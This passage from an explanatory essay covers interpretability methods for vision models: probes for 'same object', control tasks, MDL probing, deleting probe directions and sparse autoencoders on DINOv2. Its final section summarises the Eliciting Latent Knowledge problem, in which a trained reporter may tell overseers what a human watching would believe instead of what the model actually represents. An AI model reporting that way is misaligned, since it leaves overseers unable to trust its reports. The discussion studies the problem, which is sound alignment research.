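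To choose such images, researchers can label each pair of patches under each competing concept and keep the pairs where the labels differ. Two patches on one individual nearly always share a kind, which leaves four useful combinations of labels. The five pairs above cover three. Two mugs on a tray that somebody carries across the room would supply the fourth, since they match in kind and move together but are different individuals. This combination is especially useful because it separates "same individual" from both rivals at once.

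Simpler rival concepts, such as "close together" and "same colour", need to be tested the same way, so each combination should include near and far pairs, and matching and contrasting colours. Funke and colleagues describe a method that Tal Golan and colleagues introduced in 2019 for finding test images automatically. It generates "controversial stimuli", synthetic images designed to draw different responses from two models. Researchers could train one probe for each rival concept, search for images on which the probes disagree most, and show those images to people. The search may produce images so strange that people have no settled answer either. Even with well-chosen images, the test can rule out only the rivals that researchers thought to include.

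### What the probe could have learned by itself

A high score may also reflect the probe's own ability to learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised the classic check for this in work on language. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "ran" might have tag 7 in every sentence. Because the tags have no meaning, a probe has to memorize which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

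| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units was almost as good at meaningless tags as at real ones. Reducing it to 10 units lowered its score on the real task by a tenth of a point and made it far more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help. A bilinear probe, which multiplies two vectors much as the same-object probe does, scored 89.0 per cent on a task about pairs of words and 82.4 per cent on its control. So even simple probes for relations can have low selectivity.

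A control for the same-object probe could pair each photograph with the outlines from a different photograph. The outlines would have realistic shapes and sizes but be unrelated to the image, so the probe could learn only general regularities, mainly that nearby patches tend to belong to the same object.

Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48 per cent on random tags and so looked unselective, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the mistaken assumption that only the probe can supply information about random tags. Each tag depends only on the word, which a model's vectors normally encode, so control accuracy partly measures how easily the word can be recovered. Hewitt and Liang's results are consistent with this. Probes on ELMo's second layer had lower accuracy on the real task than probes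 on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is harder to recover from the second layer.

Accuracy can be replaced by the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) takes this approach. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, sender and receiver train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, half "same" and half "different", which would take 1,000 bits to send uncompressed. If a probe learns the pattern from the first 100 labels and each of the rest then takes 0.2 bits, the total is 100 + 180 = 280 bits. If a probe needs 800 labels to reach the same accuracy, the total is 800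 + 40 = 840 bits. The lower total shows that the pattern was much more accessible to the first probe, even though both end up equally accurate.

Researchers still use control tasks, now often to test a particular alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful from unsuccessful internal states in language models' step-by-step reasoning. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting a state's position in the chain. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control. For objects, Khalil Sabri and colleagues similarly ruled out relative position as an explanation by matching pairs of patches for distance and direction.

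*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the target property. A probe that detects "same kind" would also be highly selective when scored against "same individual" labels, because the two labels agree on nearly all pairs.

Limiting a probe's capacity can also hide what a model contains. No linear probe can express the same-object relation, so researchers who always used the simplest probe would have missed it. Huang and colleagues instead restricted the form of their quadratic probe for coloured shapes, making the detectors for a red square and a red circle share their weights for "red". This cut the number of weights to a sixth but raised the remaining uncertainty about the objects only from 22.0 to 24.4 bits. The result goes beyond showing that the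 objects can be decoded, because it suggests that the summary token combines colour and shape in a regular way that carries over from one object to another.

### Removing and editing what the probe found

To test whether a model uses what a probe has read, researchers commonly delete the direction along which the probe read the concept and see how much worse the model does. If **ŵ** is that direction, scaled to length one, the edited vector is

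**h**′ = **h** − (**h**·**ŵ**)**ŵ**.

Jiang (2026) showed in *Refit the Probe* that deleting what a probe reads can leave all of the information in place. Suppose a layer stores the answer to a yes-or-no question twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, *y*). If later layers read the first number, the model fails, and researchers may conclude that it needed the information, even though the information is still there. If later layers read the second number instead, the model performs as before, and researchers may conclude that it never used the information.

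Jiang tested this in networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting a probe's direction, he trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion in one network, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. Other researchers had introduced a better test, which deletes one direction after another and trains a new probe each time, until no linear probe beats chance. When Jiang used this test, relative accuracy fell by 71 and 89 per cent for two pretrained models, compared with under 3 per cent when he deleted equally many random directions. In every pretrained model, the most readable layer was different from the layer where deletion did the most damage.

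These were sequence models, but the warning applies to vision models too. When Li and colleagues shuffled the same-object signal in DINOv2, a retrained classifier still reached about four-fifths of its earlier score on individuals. Either much of the information survived, or the score depends heavily on other things. Jiang's remedy doesn't carry over directly, because it removes only what a linear probe can detect.

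Editing an item can give stronger evidence than removing it, because the concept predicts a particular change. If an engineer replaces the item for the left mug with the item for the right mug, a robot told to fetch the left one should reach for the right one and otherwise behave the same. However, Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues (2024), who found that an edit can produce the expected output through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. The test would then show what the model can do when edited without showing how it ordinarily works.

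### Concepts that nobody labelled

Probes look only for concepts that researchers chose in advance. To discover others, researchers can train a sparse dictionary, a long list of vectors from which each embedding can be rebuilt using only a few at a time:

**x** ≈ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ**d**ⱼ, with only a few *z*ⱼ above zero.

Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (3, 4) is three times the first entry plus four times the second, and also five times the third. Training favours the description that uses one entry, because researchers hope each entry will then stand for something a person can recognise. The network that learns the dictionary is called a sparse autoencoder.

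Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 entries for DINOv2-Base from 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. The dictionary represented each token with about eight entries and accounted for more than 88 per cent of the variation in the embeddings. Fel and colleagues then measured how much each entry contributed to classifiers trained for different tasks.

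Some entries correspond to visual cues that people have long described. Those that mattered most for judging depth fell mainly into three groups, which responded to converging lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. The 50 that mattered most for dividing an image by kind of object all followed contours, such as those of an animal's ears or a tower. DINOv2 seems to represent boundaries in a similar way across very different objects, though a contour doesn't by itself determine which regions belong together.

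Other entries match no ordinary word. For several categories, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important entries was active across much of the image but not on the animal. When the researchers masked the animal, the entry stopped being active, so it was not simply detecting background. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. The nearest description is something like "not the rabbit, in a picture with a rabbit", which nobody would think to give an annotator as a label. Someone looking at a map of where the entry is active could also wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on grass or sky.

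Hundreds of entries were active only in the registers, DINOv2's extra tokens. These entries responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. Three entries were active throughout the data and marked whether a patch lay towards the left, right or bottom.

A dictionary like this is not an obvious place to find the concept of an individual mug. Each entry has one value per patch and is meant to have the same meaning in every photograph, but belonging to the same mug is a relation between two patches. To identify that relation, researchers would have to compare the entries active at both patches, including those for position. A photograph of two rabbits could be used to test the Elsewhere entries. An entry that tracked one rabbit should stay active on the other, while an entry for rabbits in general should be inactive on both.

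The list of entries may not be unique either. Because each attention head averages vectors and a layer adds up the heads' results, Fel and colleagues suggest that an embedding may be a sum of mixtures, one placing the patch near "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colours. They regard their evidence for this as preliminary. If they are right, the embeddings at one layer don't determine which sets of vectors went into the sum. For example, you can get a regular hexagon by adding every point of a triangle to every point of its mirror image, or by adding three line segments in the same way. So two dictionaries could fit a layer equally well and give different lists of concepts. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow down the possibilities.

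Researchers then have to test whether an entry responds to the concept that its most striking images suggest. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this with pairs of images edited to differ in one respect, such as a bird whose breast changed from plain to spotted. They first found the entries whose activity best matched annotators' labels, then checked whether those entries switched on or off with the edit. Allowing up to three entries per concept gave better matches than allowing one, so a single human concept was often spread over several entries. In one common type of dictionary for CLIP, the match with labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, but the response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. An entry can therefore match the labels well by responding to things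 that merely tend to occur with the concept.

Klotz and colleagues also edited scenes with many objects, but they removed every instance of the chosen kind. That tests only whether an entry tracks the category "umbrella". Removing one of two matching umbrellas would test whether anything in the model tracks an individual umbrella.

Automatic scores cannot yet replace such tests. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared common measures of dictionary quality on three vision models, including DINOv2. Most measures correlated at best moderately with one another, and none correlated highly with a score based on whether a language model could describe a dictionary entry and then predict where it would be active. That score correlated with people's performance on the same task at 0.62, but the comparison used only 14 images, and the 95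 per cent interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

### What a person would say and what the model represents

Matching part of a model to a human concept normally depends on labels from people, who can be wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines this problem by imagining an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show. A second, the "reporter", takes the first network's internal state as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor may represent the theft even though a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong.

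People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that two very different reporters would do well on those questions. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into words, while the other works out what a person looking at the screen would believe and answers with that. The two give the same answers whenever people are right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider many ways of favouring the translator, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow, and describe how each could fail.

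A same-object probe trained on annotators' outlines is a simple reporter. Suppose a mug on a shelf has cracked into two halves that still stand pressed together, with the crack visible only from behind. A robot passed behind the shelf a minute ago, and its video model registered the crack. An annotator sees one frame from the front and outlines a single mug. Should a readout of the video model assign the two halves to the same object?

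How many objects the broken mug counts as depends on which concept the engineer wants. As a perceptual unit, the mug is one thing, because it looks whole from the front. As a member of a named kind, it is arguably one broken mug, just as adults count a fork in two pieces as one fork. But it is two Spelke objects, because half of it will stay on the shelf when the robot lifts the handle. An engineer who wants the robot to carry mugs safely needs the concept of a Spelke object. By that standard, the annotator's single outline is a mistake, which the annotator would withdraw after seeing the back.

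A correct readout for Spelke objects should therefore output "different" if the model represents the crack. If the robot never saw the back, the model may well represent a single solid mug. A correct readout should then output "same", even though this is false, because it should report the model's own estimate of the physical facts. Correcting that estimate requires improving the model.

Ordinary training on human labels can favour a readout that predicts the annotators over one that translates what the model represents. Suppose annotators label 1,000 pairs of patches and misjudge ten, while the model represents all 1,000 correctly. The readout that translates the model agrees with 990 labels, and the one that predicts the annotators agrees with all 1,000, so training favours the second. Discarding the ten mistakes produces a tie. If somebody lifts every object and corrects the labels, the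 first readout agrees with all 1,000 and the second with 990, but only because a person discovered those particular mistakes.

The problem may be milder for objects, because a quadratic probe is too simple to work out what an annotator would believe about a scene. Limiting the probe's capacity may therefore favour the translator. This argument is weaker when the model already represents what people would outline, because a simple probe could then read that off directly. The Segment Anything models probably have such a representation. DINO models were trained without outlines, so they are a better place to look for a division into objects that doesn't come from annotators.

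Researchers could test this with props such as cracked mugs, cups glued to saucers, and hollow boxes made to look like rows of books. Annotators would label the props from a single photograph, and someone else would label them after trying to pull them apart. The researchers would give a video model footage of each prop from enough angles to show which parts are joined. They could then simulate a push on a cracked mug, as SpelkeNet does, and check whether the two halves separate in the predicted motion. If the halves did separate, but a probe trained on ordinary outlines still assigned them to one object, the probe would be reproducing the annotators' labels rather than the model's own grouping.
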